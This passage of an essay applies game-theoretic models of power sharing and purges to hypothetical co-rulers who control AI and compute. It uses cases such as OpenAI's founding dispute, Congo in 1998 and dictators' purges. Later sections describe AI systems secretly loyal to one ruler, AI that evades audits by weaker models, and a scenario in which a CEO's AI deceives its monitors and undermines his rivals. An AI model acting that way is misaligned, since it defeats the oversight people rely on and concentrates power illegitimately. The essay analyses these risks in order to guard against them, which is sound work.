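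Paine and Chadefaux reach such different conclusions partly because they start from different situations. In Chadefaux's model, the rising side gives up strength to cancel a shift that was already coming, while in Paine's, sharing power creates the shift. Co-rulers therefore have a reason to prefer deals that weaken one ruler without arming another. The ruler with the cluster could switch off 20,000 chips or delay a training run, and his partners would be no better able to attack him or each other. The United States did much the same when it scrapped its ships instead of giving them to Britain. The rulers would lose what the idle chips could have produced, and someone would have to make sure the chips stayed off.

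### How OpenAI's founders failed to share control

In 2017 four of OpenAI's founders tried to agree on who would control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at many tasks. They were Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, the main donor to what was then a nonprofit laboratory. They had not yet built AGI, and had concluded that it would take billions of dollars' worth of compute. On 11 August the laboratory's AI beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that it was time for the next step, and the founders spent about six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company.

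Musk turned down a proposal to give all four equal shares and asked for a majority that would shrink as investors joined, according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*, a report from the trial years later. Brockman testified that Musk had said his business experience entitled him to a majority and that he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. According to Reuters' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026), Brockman said one meeting ended when Musk said "I decline", picked up a painting of a Tesla that Sutskever had made for him and stormed out, saying he would withhold new funding until they settled the matter. DW reported that Altman recalled Musk demanding 90% of the equity early on. By 4 September, Musk's firm demand was between 50% and 60%, according to a message from Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk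 who passed information between the founders.

Musk set out his plan for the board in an email to Sutskever on 13 September. He would appoint four directors, and the other three founders would hold one seat each. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that "this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 members and probably 16, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence. He added that if everyone else they had invited was truly against them, they should probably lose.

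New directors could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two members could therefore block an appointment, and Musk would have chosen four of the seven. The other founders could also have blocked his candidates, but a deadlock would have left him in control. Musk may have sincerely meant to dilute his power, but his plan depended on his cooperation after he had gained it. In Chadefaux's solution, the stronger party gives up strength first.

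Sutskever and Brockman raised this objection in a 20 September email titled "Honest Thoughts", which Kastner later quoted. They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it mattered a great deal to him. They feared that as the company got closer to AGI, he would decide to keep control, whatever he intended at the time.

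Musk had apparently told the two founders that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual. In 2023 OpenAI's staff defeated the board by threatening to leave, but the two founders were thinking of a later stage, when the company might hardly need its staff.

They also admitted that they had neglected the question of control because their own shares seemed good enough. In effect, they had almost accepted a large share of the spoils instead of power. They did not fully trust Altman either. In the same email, they asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI fitted with his political goals.

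Musk answered nine minutes later that this was the final straw and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports Zilis's testimony that the founders considered many structures but that all four never agreed on any of them. Musk later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. The others rejected the proposal, and he left the board in February 2018. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the next year. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024.

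### Two accounts of the promise

Musk testified that he had always meant his majority to shrink quickly as new investors came in, and that the other founders "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously". Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports his belief that they wanted as many of the shares as possible for themselves. He had given about $38 million, and Altman acknowledged in court that Musk had been offering a lot of money and a valuable name. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster* (2026) reports that Musk expected his stake to fall below 50% "probably within a few years". That might have seemed a long time to partners who thought AGI could arrive within the same period.

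Brockman's private journal gave Musk's lawyers some support. In 2017 he asked himself what would get him to $1 billion, and his stake was worth almost $30 billion by the time of the trial. That November he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints more of these notes and argues that they record private doubts during a difficult negotiation. OpenAI says that the founders never told Musk they had accepted his terms, and that they kept trying to work with him after September.

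Altman testified that Musk told the other founders he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. When they asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk replied that perhaps it should pass to his children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Brockman said that Musk intended to decide for himself when to give up control. He said he and Sutskever would have accepted Musk as chief executive with a majority of the shares, as long as Musk did not have total control over AGI.

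The court never decided which account was right. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the jury took less than two hours, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that he said he would appeal.

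The emails are better evidence than the testimony because the founders wrote them before anyone knew what OpenAI would be worth. However, OpenAI chose which ones to publish in its defence. The emails show that people can foresee a commitment problem and turn down a profitable partnership because of it. Personal dislike and money clearly played a part too, so nobody can say how much of the failure was due to fear of Musk's future power.

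The founders had an easier task than co-rulers would in one respect, because they could have written the dilution into a contract with a fixed date and gone to court if Musk broke it. Altman's complaint about the unsigned contract makes sense only because a signed one could have been enforced. Three rulers with no court above them could not rely on a contract, so they would have to move the chips or the guards to dilute one ruler's control.

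The founders also had much less to fear from failure than co-rulers would. Musk did not risk arrest by leaving, and he had enough money to build another AI company. A co-ruler who walked out of such a meeting would still live in the same country as the cluster, and the others would have to decide what to do about him before he reached his troops.

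## Whether the other rulers notice a lead and act together in time

Musk's partners knew what he wanted because he told them in an email. A co-ruler who wants more power has a strong reason not to tell the others. If he controls the computing cluster, he can keep attending meetings and voting with them while taking a little more power each month. His partners can stop him only if they notice, agree on what they have seen, and act while they are still strong enough to win.

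### Small steps towards one-man rule

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models this contest between a dictator and his ruling coalition, the allies whose support keeps him in office. In each round, the dictator can use his position to take some power from the allies. They can't fully see what he is doing, and they can deter him only by threatening a coup, which may fail. If he takes power and isn't overthrown, he enters the next round stronger and has less to fear from a coup.

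The result can be either a contested dictatorship, in which the allies could still remove the dictator and that threat restrains him much of the time, or an established one, in which he has become too strong for them to threaten credibly. Svolik finds that allies seldom remove established dictators, although insiders carried out about two-thirds of all unconstitutional removals of dictators between 1946 and 2008.

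A made-up example shows why allies might let this happen. Suppose they hold half of the spoils. A coup would give them a 55% chance of winning everything, but they would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the spoils whether or not it succeeded. A coup is then worth 45% to them on average. If the dictator cuts their share to 47%, they do better by accepting it. But he has also lowered their chance of winning a coup to 52%, so a coup is now worth only 42%, and he can cut their share to 44%. After ten such cuts they have 20%, and a coup was never worth more to them than accepting the latest cut.

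Allies who foresaw all ten rounds would fight in the first one, as in Powell's model. But allies can't tell whether a cut from 50% to 47% is the start of a takeover, a single act of greed or the result of a bad year. Even if they guess correctly, a small doubt about whether a coup would succeed weakens their threat to attempt one.

Svolik considers this path to one-man rule possible but unlikely, since a dictator has to succeed several times along the way. If he needs five successes in a row and each has an even chance, he gets there about 3% of the time. AI could change both the odds of each success and the number he needs. If his partners miss nine out of ten of his moves, he succeeds five times in a row 59% of the time. If a single new model is worth several ordinary moves, so that he needs only two successes, he gets there 25% of the time, even if each still has a 50% chance.

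### What a ruling council can check

Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, explain what a politburo or ruling council adds when its members' only means of enforcement is rebellion. In their model, there are spoils to share in a good year and none in a crisis, and only the ruler knows which it is. When he tells his allies that there is nothing to share, they can't distinguish a crisis from a lie. If they always believed him, he would report a crisis every year. So they have to consider rebelling whenever he reports one, even though he may be telling the truth. The ruler who controls the cluster would put his partners in the same position if he reported that a fault had shut down a third of the machines.

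Let π be the probability of a good year, m the share of a good year's spoils that the ruler owes his allies, and φ the chance that a rebellion succeeds. The discount factor δ again measures how much he values next year's spoils compared with this year's. Without a council, he keeps his word if

δ ≥ m / (m + φ(π − m))

A council that reviews the accounts lets the allies check his report. He then keeps his word if

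δ ≥ m / (m + πφ(1 − m))

The second condition is only slightly easier to meet. Suppose four years in five are good, the allies are due 40% of the spoils, and δ is 0.95. Without a council, the ruler keeps his word if a rebellion would have at least a 5.3% chance of success. A council lowers that threshold to 4.4%.

The council does far more to prevent needless rebellions. If a rebellion has an even chance of success, a ruler without a council has a 10% chance of falling each year, because his allies respond to every crisis as if he had cheated them. Even an honest ruler has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten years. If a council reveals everything, the allies have no reason to rebel in a crisis.

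Fixed procedures also help, as Svolik notes, because the other rulers can easily see when someone breaks them. Co-rulers could agree to list every computing job above a certain size on the council's agenda. Any large job missing from the agenda would then be a breach, and the other rulers would not have to work out its purpose.

But the council works only while its members could still rebel. In Boix and Svolik's model, a ruler needs the support of people who, together with him, control a share κ of all power. He controls λ himself and recruits just enough allies to make up the difference. For a rebellion to succeed, the fraction of those allies who desert him must exceed

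(2κ − 1) / (κ − λ)

If κ is 60% and the ruler holds 20% himself, the rebels need half of his allies. If he holds 30%, they need two-thirds. At 40%, a single loyal ally is enough to save him. A lead in AI could raise his own share from 20% to 40% without any change to the council's rules.

Boix and Svolik give the Soviet Politburo as an example. Its formal rules hardly changed after the purges of 1936 to 1938, but Stalin made the key decisions with four to eight men of his own choosing, often late at night and without any record. Between 1950 and 1952, when his health was failing and he was often away from Moscow, the others began to meet regularly without him, about 40 times a year, with agendas and committees. One country can't establish a general rule, but the timing fits the theory, because practice changed with the balance of power even though the written rules hardly did.

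A council of co-rulers would also have trouble getting an honest account of how a compute cluster is used. An auditor can check a treasury's books against tax receipts and bank records, but a cluster's job records come from the cluster itself, and its operator may be able to edit them. Unless the other rulers have their own source of information, such as chips that report what they are running, the council might be reviewing only the operator's version of events.

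### Three rulers and an eight-week window

Even if both partners see the lead, they may be unable to act together. Gehlbach and colleagues used the coalition model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin to explain a balance of 3, 4 and 5, and the model also applies here. Suppose the ruler with the cluster has a power of 4, the ruler with the army has 3 and the ruler with the police has 2.

The rulers divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so the ruler with the police gets 22%. He and the ruler with the army could remove the leader, since they have a combined power of 5 against the leader's 4, and his share would then rise to 40%. But as in the earlier example, he refuses because his stronger partner would remove him next, and the ruler with the army is too weak to act without him.

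If the leader's power doubles every six months while the others' power stays the same, his passes 5 after about eight weeks, and from then on he can remove both of them. The table shows how long they have to act under faster and slower growth, and how much time is left if they notice only when he has reached 4.5.

| Leader's power doubles every | Time from 4 to 5 | Time left at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
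| 12 months | 17 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 6 months | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 3 months | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 1 month | 10 days | 5 days |

These figures are about power, which may grow much more slowly than AI capability if the leader still has to build robots or win over officers. The partners' power would probably grow too. If it doubled once a year while the leader's doubled every six months, they would have about 17 weeks instead of eight.

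Eight weeks is a short time for the partners to confirm the lead and act on it. METR's team took 11 weeks to assess how much Anthropic's research was speeding up, even with Anthropic's cooperation. Co-rulers might manage with a rougher estimate, but the ruler with the cluster could delay them by disputing the measurements or offering another inspection next month. The partners would then have to agree on a plan without using any network that his AI could read, and prepare their forces without alerting him. If finding the lead took three weeks, agreeing took two and preparing took four, they would be ready after nine weeks, which is too late.

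Winning over the ruler with the police may be the hardest part, because in the model he loses either way. If he does nothing, the leader removes him in eight weeks. If he helps, the ruler with the army removes him afterwards. The ruler with the army could change this by giving him some drones or troops, so that each had 2.5. They would still have 5 between them, and neither could easily turn on the other. In the strict model, even a tiny difference in power would let the stronger of the two remove the weaker. But real fights are risky and destructive enough that rough equality would probably be enough. They would have to complete the transfer before the leader passed 5, and he might attack if he saw it happening.

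A fourth ruler could make resistance easier, as in the earlier case where rulers with powers of 3, 4 and 5 together remove one with 10. Gehlbach and colleagues report that Acemoglu and his co-authors compare this case to the Politburo's removal of Lavrentii Beria after Stalin died.

### Leaving it to somebody else

Adding more rulers also has a drawback, because each can hope that another will take the risk of confronting the leader. Suppose any one member can restrain the leader by demanding the cluster's records in open council. All members benefit if someone does, but whoever speaks up may lose his computing time or be the first to face arrest.

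Suppose this risk offsets 30% of what the objector gains from having the leader restrained. If nobody has been assigned to object, one game-theoretic solution has all members behave alike, each speaking up just often enough that the others are indifferent between speaking and waiting. In a group of n members who could object, the chance that nobody does is 0.3^(n/(n−1)). As the number of such members rises from two to ten, the chance that each speaks up falls from 70% to about 13%, and the chance that nobody does rises from 9% to 26%.

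In autocracies since 1946, officers attempted fewer coups where the ruling party was strong, and party leaders attempted fewer where the army was strong. This fits the reasoning above, since each group may have been counting on the other. But the pattern would be the same if each group feared that the other would side with the dictator.

Party leaders also attempted more coups where the army relied on armoured vehicles, which are slow and hard to use in a city. They may have acted because they did not expect the officers to do it for them. Likewise, if everyone knows that the cluster could ground the army's drones, the ruler who controls the police can no longer assume that the army will deal with the problem.

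Co-rulers could reduce the temptation to wait by making one member responsible for inspecting the cluster each month. The others would then know whom to ask if an inspection didn't happen, but the ruler with the lead would also know whom to bribe or threaten, so the co-rulers might do better to rotate the job.

### Leads that leave few traces

A ruler who is gaining an advantage through AI may do none of the things an army does when it prepares a coup, such as moving fuel and ammunition, cancelling leave and telling at least some of its officers. The signs his partners could notice depend on what he is hiding.

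Diverted compute is the easiest to find because the chips have to run somewhere. But a chip draws about as much electricity working for one ruler as for all three, so power readings wouldn't reveal the diversion. If the other rulers couldn't see the job records, they could still submit a standard job every week and time it, which would at least show how much compute they were getting.

An undisclosed capability is harder to find. The ruler with the cluster might have a model that is much better at hacking than the one his partners use, and he can keep it secret by not using it against them until he needs it. Inspectors inside the project could ask to test every model on the cluster, but they would have to know that this one existed. Engineers are the most likely to tell them, if the project still employs any.

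If the AI is secretly loyal to one ruler, the others might not see that he has a lead. All three rulers could have the same model, equal numbers of chips and equal rights to use them. A count of each ruler's drones and police systems might put their power at 4, 3 and 2. But if the AI that runs all of those systems would obey only one ruler in a crisis, the true figures are closer to 9, 0 and 0. The other two might not find out until the AI ignored their orders.

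Researchers have had some success at finding hidden aims in models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) asked four teams to investigate a model with a concealed objective. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

The result suggests that network access to a model gives co-rulers little assurance about whom it serves, and that they should ask for its training data as well as its weights. It is weak support for relying on audits, because the teams knew they were taking part in a test and were examining a 2025 model. An auditor in a ruling group might face a far more capable system and an owner who chose which data to hand over.

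### A committee that only believes it is in control

Kastner's scenario for the AI Futures Project describes what could happen if such an audit failed. He assumes that developers can reliably give AI systems the goals they intend, but that checking what goals a system has is harder. He also assumes that one company has a commanding lead and that its chief executive wants power enough to take the opportunity. Kastner admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, since developers who can't tell what goals their AI has may struggle to give it the right ones. He also notes that safety researchers at the leading companies tend to be more pessimistic about developers' ability to give AI the goals they intend.

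In the story, the company's AI already secretly serves the chief executive when the government sets up an Oversight Committee to control it. The committee takes away his special access and makes decisions by vote, so he has formally lost power. Later, the government shuts down the rival American projects and gives their compute to his company. The heads of those projects believe they now share control. Several of them distrust him, and they get permission to use their own AI systems to examine his for hidden loyalties.

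The tests find nothing, because his AI is much more capable than the systems examining it. The rivals remain suspicious, but the committee puts this down to envy, which some of them do feel. Nobody is willing to stop using the best available AI during a race with China. Co-rulers could easily make the same mistake, because the person most likely to suspect the ruler with the cluster is his main competitor, whom the others have the most reason to ignore.

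Critics most doubted the later stages of the scenario, in which the AI quietly boosts the chief executive's public standing and undermines his opponents. One argued that such subtle help would probably multiply his odds of becoming dictator by no more than ten, because the people losing power would notice anything stronger. A 1% chance would then rise to at most about 9%. A defender of the scenario replied that the AI would be millions of coordinated copies that knew what every important person wanted. The critic then accepted that a wildly superhuman AI would probably succeed, but remained unsure about a weaker one.

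This objection is much weaker for a ruling group. If a co-ruler has a one-in-three chance of ending up in sole control, a tenfold improvement in his odds raises that chance to 83%. He already has an office, guards and access to the other rulers, and he doesn't need to win over the public.

Another criticism is that the plot could endanger the plotter. To keep his secret, the AI has to be good at deceiving the people and systems that monitor it, and it could use the same ability to pursue its own aims. The AI Futures Project hopes this danger will deter some people. It may deter a cautious ruler who is content with his share, but it is less likely to deter one who expects his partners to remove him soon, because he has less to lose.

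The AI Futures Project expects a concerned government to find it considerably easier to stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves than to stop AI from developing harmful goals on its own. It recommends early transparency, followed by tamper-proof oversight of everyone at the company by the time AI can conceal its goals and shape its successors. Ideally, no single person or AI system would understand the whole monitoring system. A government can impose these rules on a company from above, but co-rulers would have to impose them on a fellow ruler, who is most likely to agree before he has a lead to protect.

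### Attacks on a lead that does not exist

The partners may also see a lead where there is none. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) study this problem among states. They note that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in weapons. If rivals can see that investment, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace holds. If they can't, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present its rivals with the result. Knowing this, the rivals may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

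Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Some of the same conditions would hold among co-rulers, because an arrest can be quick and easy while a secret training run is hard to see.

The earlier example of the rulers with the army and the cluster gives a rough idea of how little suspicion might lead a ruler to attack. They are equally strong, so lasting peace is worth 10 to each and fighting now is worth 8. Suppose the ruler with the cluster may have secretly begun a training run that will raise his chance of winning to 80% next year, after which he would dictate terms. If he has, and the ruler with the army doesn't attack, the ruler with the army gets half of this year's spoils and very little afterwards, worth about 2.4 in total. He therefore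 does better by attacking now if he thinks the chance that the run exists is above 26%.

If each side would lose only 0.02 of the spoils by fighting, instead of 0.1, a ruler attacks once he sees a 6.6% chance that the other has a secret run. If his suspicions were accurate on average and he attacked at just above that level, about 93 out of 100 such attacks would hit a ruler who had no secret run.

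Mutual fear can cause such a fight even if neither ruler had planned anything. Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, models a ruler who occasionally gets a chance to increase her power, up to a physical limit set by factors such as military technology and geography. If the physical limit is moderate, she and the opposition can settle on a lower limit, because she knows that the opposition will fight if she exceeds it. But unless the physical limit is fairly low, they can also end up fighting. The opposition fights at the first opportunity because it expects her to take as much power as she can, and she has no reason to hold back because she expects it to fight whatever she does.

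If the physical limit is extremely high, no such understanding is possible, and AI might raise it that far. Whoever controls a cluster that could one day run the army, the police and the ministries could eventually take almost everything. Luo also finds that talking helps the two sides avoid mutual suspicion but makes it much harder for the ruler to commit to restraint, presumably because a ruler who oversteps can then talk her way out of the punishment.

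A good inspection can help more than talk, because it gives an innocent ruler a way to clear himself. Suppose the ruler with the army thinks there is a 10% chance of a secret run, and he would lose so little by fighting that he would attack once the chance reached 6.6%. He first sends inspectors, who would find 90% of secret runs and raise a false alarm in 5% of honest cases. If they find nothing, his suspicion falls to about 1% and he stays at peace. If they raise an alarm, there is still a one-in-three chance that his partner is innocent.

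If inspectors find only 30% of secret runs, a clean report lowers the ruler's suspicion of his partner only to 7.6%. That is still high enough for him to attack, so he would arrest an innocent partner who had passed the inspection.

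## What past ruling groups and rivalries show

Dictators have had good reason to fear their colleagues. Of the 303 dictators in Svolik's data who were removed unconstitutionally, insiders removed 205, or about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16.

The count leaves out dictators who died in office or stepped down under the rules, and it doesn't show why the insiders acted. An officer may overthrow a president because he expects to lose power himself, because he wants the job, or because a war is going badly. The figures therefore show where the danger comes from, but not whether power shifts cause it. If AI policing made uprisings hopeless, insiders would probably account for an even larger share.

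### Partners who expel each other

Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, studied groups much more like the three rulers of the opening case. In many African governments, the people who had seized power together then shared control of the army and police. No faction could be sure the others would not use their soldiers to take full power, so each placed trusted people in key posts. Hendrix explains, in a review of Roessler's later book, that this alarmed the other factions and gave them a reason to strike first.

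Roessler combined an existing data set on which ethnic groups take part in government with his own records of who plotted coups and rebellions. He found that rulers were significantly more likely to exclude the co-conspirators who had helped them into office than to exclude other groups in the government. In the first three years after being excluded, these former partners and their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they held top posts.

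That ratio doesn't show how common rebellion was. If half a percent of such groups rebelled each year while in government, about 8% would do so each year after a purge. Rulers may also have expelled the partners who were already closest to rebelling, so the purge itself probably caused only part of the difference.

Rulers accept the risk of civil war because a coup is more dangerous to them personally. A partner with an office in the capital can arrest the president overnight, but once expelled to the countryside he has to fight his way back. Expelling him also means losing his contacts. Bleck (2020), in *Philip Roessler. Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, describes such a loss in Sudan. President Omar al-Bashir and his ally Ali Osman Taha feared that Hassan al-Turabi's network would take over the government, and the regime split along ethnic and regional lines. The split removed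 the intermediaries who had helped the regime contain an earlier rebellion in Darfur, and left it far less able to prevent the war that broke out there in 2003.

Co-rulers with AI would fear each other as the members of these governments did, but acting on that fear might not carry the same risk. A co-ruler whose power comes from access to a cluster has no home region to flee to. If his partners cancel his access and arrest him, nobody may rebel on his behalf, and AI surveillance could replace his informants. Expelling him would then be much less risky than expelling a rival was for the rulers Roessler studied. If he kept a copy of the weights and some chips in a friendly country, he would have something like a rebel base.

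Roessler and Ohls argue in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States* that lasting power sharing depends on a balance of threats, in which the ruler's group and its rival can each mobilise enough people to threaten to retake the state if the other shuts it out. Other scholars emphasise outside mediators or strong formal institutions. Bleck reports that countries with this balance are less likely to have rebellions but more likely to have coups. Co-rulers who disbanded their separate forces to reassure one another could therefore destroy the balance that had kept all of them in the government. Automated forces could also destroy it by making large numbers of human supporters less useful.

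### The break in Congo in 1998

Roessler's book treats the war that began in Congo in August 1998 as a typical case of bargaining failure between co-conspirators. In May 1997 a rebel alliance heavily backed by Rwanda's army had overthrown Mobutu Sese Seko. Its leader, Laurent Kabila, became president, and the Rwandan officer James Kabarebe became chief of staff of Congo's new army. Kabila expelled the Rwandans just over a year later. According to African Arguments' *Africa's Great War Internal Dynamics* (2011), the war that followed drew in nine governments and killed between 3 and 5 million people.

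*How a Dispute Between Comrades in Congo Sparked Africa's Deadliest War* (Wondo Omanyundu, 2017), an extract republished from a book by Roessler and Harry Verhoeven, follows the break day by day. Searches for weapons had become common even at meetings of the Council of Ministers. Kabarebe lost his post in mid-July. While Kabila was visiting Cuba, a rumour spread that Kabarebe planned to shoot down his plane on its return. Kabila cut the trip short, consulted a few close advisers and, near midnight on 27 July, had state television announce that foreign troops must leave within 48 hours.

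Kabarebe flew out the next day. On 2 August the 10th Brigade, the best unit in the Congolese army and fiercely loyal to him, rebelled in the east. Kabarebe took four civilian planes and attacked Kitona, nearly 2,000 kilometres away on the Atlantic coast. His forces almost captured the capital before Angolan and Zimbabwean troops stopped them.

These events fit the mutual-fear explanation better than Powell's. Each side suspected the other of preparing to strike, but nothing in this account suggests a large shift in power that both could foresee. Verhoeven and Roessler, in *When Comrades Go to War*, blame the war on a lack of institutions that could have settled disputes and divided the spoils. LSE's *Book Review* (2018) also emphasises weak organisation, poor communication and growing suspicion, especially of Rwanda. The book is based on hundreds of interviews with protagonists, according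 to Georgetown University in Qatar's *Why Comrades Go to War*. That is unusually rich evidence about a secretive group, but people who helped start the war have reason to remember it as forced on them by the other side.

Kabila could dismiss Kabarebe, but he couldn't end the 10th Brigade's loyalty to him. If the brigade had consisted of drones that obeyed whoever held the right credentials, Kabila might have kept control of it by changing the credentials. Kabarebe could also return to a neighbouring state whose army would fight for him. Two foreign governments decided the battle for the capital, which no comparison of the two men's strength would have predicted. A co-ruler planning to seize a compute cluster would likewise have to guess which foreign powers might help his partners.

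### Purges by temporarily strong dictators

In Roessler's account, rulers expel partners because they feel threatened. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, objects that this would be a dangerous time to expel them. In 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. The army refused to obey the new chief, and within 17 hours it had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. Uganda's president, Milton Obote, similarly lost power in 1971 to Idi Amin, the commander he was trying to weaken.

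In Sudduth's model, a dictator can purge safely when his officers are weak now but expect to recover. Suppose their chance of a successful coup is 20% this year and would rise to 50% next year. The dictator can remove enough of them to keep next year's chance at 20%. The officers can see what he is doing, but they let him because a coup now would be no better for them than waiting. If their chance is instead 50% this year and will fall to 20% next year even without a purge, they attack at once, since the model gives the dictator no chance to buy them off this year.

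If the cluster keeps improving, the ruler with the army will keep losing power relative to whoever controls it. A software fault that grounded his drones for a month would weaken him only temporarily, but his partners could use that month to take away his commands.

To test the argument, Sudduth collected news reports of military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Purges occurred in 320 of about 3,200 leader-years, each representing one year of a leader's time in office. Sudduth reasoned that a successful coup briefly discourages further plots because it has just shown how many armed men support the new leader. The results fit this reasoning. Leaders who had taken power in a coup faced a significantly lower risk of being overthrown by another coup until about their third year, and were significantly more likely to purge officers until about their sixth.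 Leaders who had come to power in other ways were most at risk of a coup at the start, when they purged least.

Sudduth also compared each leader's estimated coup risk with the usual level in his country. The results imply that when this risk falls by one percentage point, the odds of a purge reaching higher-ranking officers rise by roughly 10%. A one-point fall is large, since a typical leader's risk was around 1% or 2% a year. However, the risk estimates come from a statistical model of past coups, so they measure the officers' real chances only indirectly.

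Roessler and Sudduth disagree about whether new coup leaders are in unusual danger, but their accounts of motive and timing can both be right. A dictator may purge his partners because he fears what they will be able to do in two years, and act this month because they can do little to stop him now. In *To Purge or Not to Purge*, Goldring and Matthews (2021) support the account of motive with their finding that dictators are more likely to purge the first generation of their regime's elites, who are more powerful and better connected than later elites.

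A successful purge also makes the next one easier. Sudduth (2026) reports in *Double-Edged Swords* that a military purge within the past three years makes a successful attempt to remove the leader nearly 13% less likely. Xi Jinping has removed five of the six generals on China's Central Military Commission since 2022. One was Zhang Youxia, whom observers had regarded as a close ally. The defence ministry announced an investigation into him in January 2026.

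AI could change when rulers purge their partners. In Sudduth's model, a purge weakens the officers only in the next period, because dismissed commanders keep their followers for a while. That delay gave Musharraf's supporters time to rescue him. If the ruler who controls the computing cluster can lock a partner out of every drone and police system in a few seconds, the partner has no chance to respond, and the ruler doesn't have to wait until the partner is weak.

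Dictators have also refrained from removing able officers because they needed them. Saddam Hussein promoted loyal men and dismissed able ones for years, but when he realised that losing the war with Iran could cost him his position, he began promoting on merit. Iraq's army improved rapidly in 1987 and 1988. A ruler whose AI could plan campaigns and command drones would need able generals less, so a foreign threat might no longer protect them from dismissal.

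### Rebels who go on sharing power

Some armed partners stay together for decades. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine studied African regimes from 1960 to 2017 and found that those founded in rebellion seldom broke down and had fewer coups than other authoritarian regimes. Their leaders were also more likely to appoint a defence minister, typically a senior figure from the rebellion, which put a powerful colleague in charge of the army.

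Meng and Paine explain this by how the rebels fought the war. In a long and intense conflict, a rebel leader has to give his commanders real control of troops or he will lose. By the time they take the capital, he and his commanders have dealt with one another for years, which makes their later promises credible. The rebels also replace the old state's army with their own, so the new rulers don't have to bargain with officers they have never trusted.

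Congo seems consistent with this, even though Kabila also came to power through a rebellion. His campaign lasted only seven months, and Kabarebe directed all of its military operations. Kabila had little time to build an army of his own or learn how his new partners would behave in a crisis.

Part of the pattern may be a selection effect. Rebel movements whose commanders betray one another are likely to lose the war, so the winners are disproportionately movements whose members could already trust each other. Co-rulers who had never fought together could copy the practice of appointing a strong defence minister without getting the same stability.

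If three old comrades ruled such a country and then acquired a powerful AI system, their history would still limit suspicion between them. A ruler who had known his partner for twenty years might never suspect him of a secret training run strongly enough to attack. Their history would do much less to curb the temptation to rule alone, because they learned to trust each other when none of them could govern without the rest. That is poor evidence of how one would behave once he could. The defence minister's post would also lose its value as a guarantee if machines that another ruler could command replaced his soldiers.

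A group that took power with the help of AI might never build this kind of trust. Its leader could run the whole campaign through AI systems, so he would not need to give anyone else real control. His colleagues would come to power without troops of their own and without knowing how he treats partners who can resist him.

### Rivalries between states

Wars are much better recorded than palace quarrels, but the theory is still difficult to test on wars. It concerns the power shifts that leaders expected, and governments rarely write down such forecasts. A researcher who measures how power changed afterwards will miss the most important cases. If a declining state attacks and wins, the rise it feared never happens, so the war seems unrelated to a power shift.

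Elections provide a better record of expectations. In research by Rui de Figueiredo that Powell cites, American state parties that protected their policies when they expected to lose power used the line-item veto, which lets a governor strike single items from a budget, and laws that fix how agencies must make decisions. But a party that loses an American election can expect to survive and compete in the next one, while a co-ruler who loses power may not.

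Powell has also doubted that economic growth shifts power between states quickly enough to cause war through his mechanism. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose two states start with equal economies, one grows 5% a year faster, and each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined economy. The faster-growing state's chance rises from 50% to 51.2% in the first year and reaches 62% after ten. Both rises are far too small to rule out peace in the earlier example, where each side lost a tenth of the spoils by fighting.

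If one side's strength instead doubled every six months while the other's stayed the same, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 80% in a year. Powell's doubt is therefore a good reason to be sceptical about wars between slowly growing economies, but it is little reassurance about AI if better models produce force that quickly.

Burdette and Demelash developed a framework of political variables that make preventive attacks more or less likely in the race to build AGI, and applied it to three scenarios. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. They kept this conclusion in a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

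There have been no AI wars to study, so this analysis concerns possible futures. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at the policy research organisation RAND, gives some practical reasons why states might not attack each other over AI. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to have reliable enough intelligence about the other's progress to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to attack.

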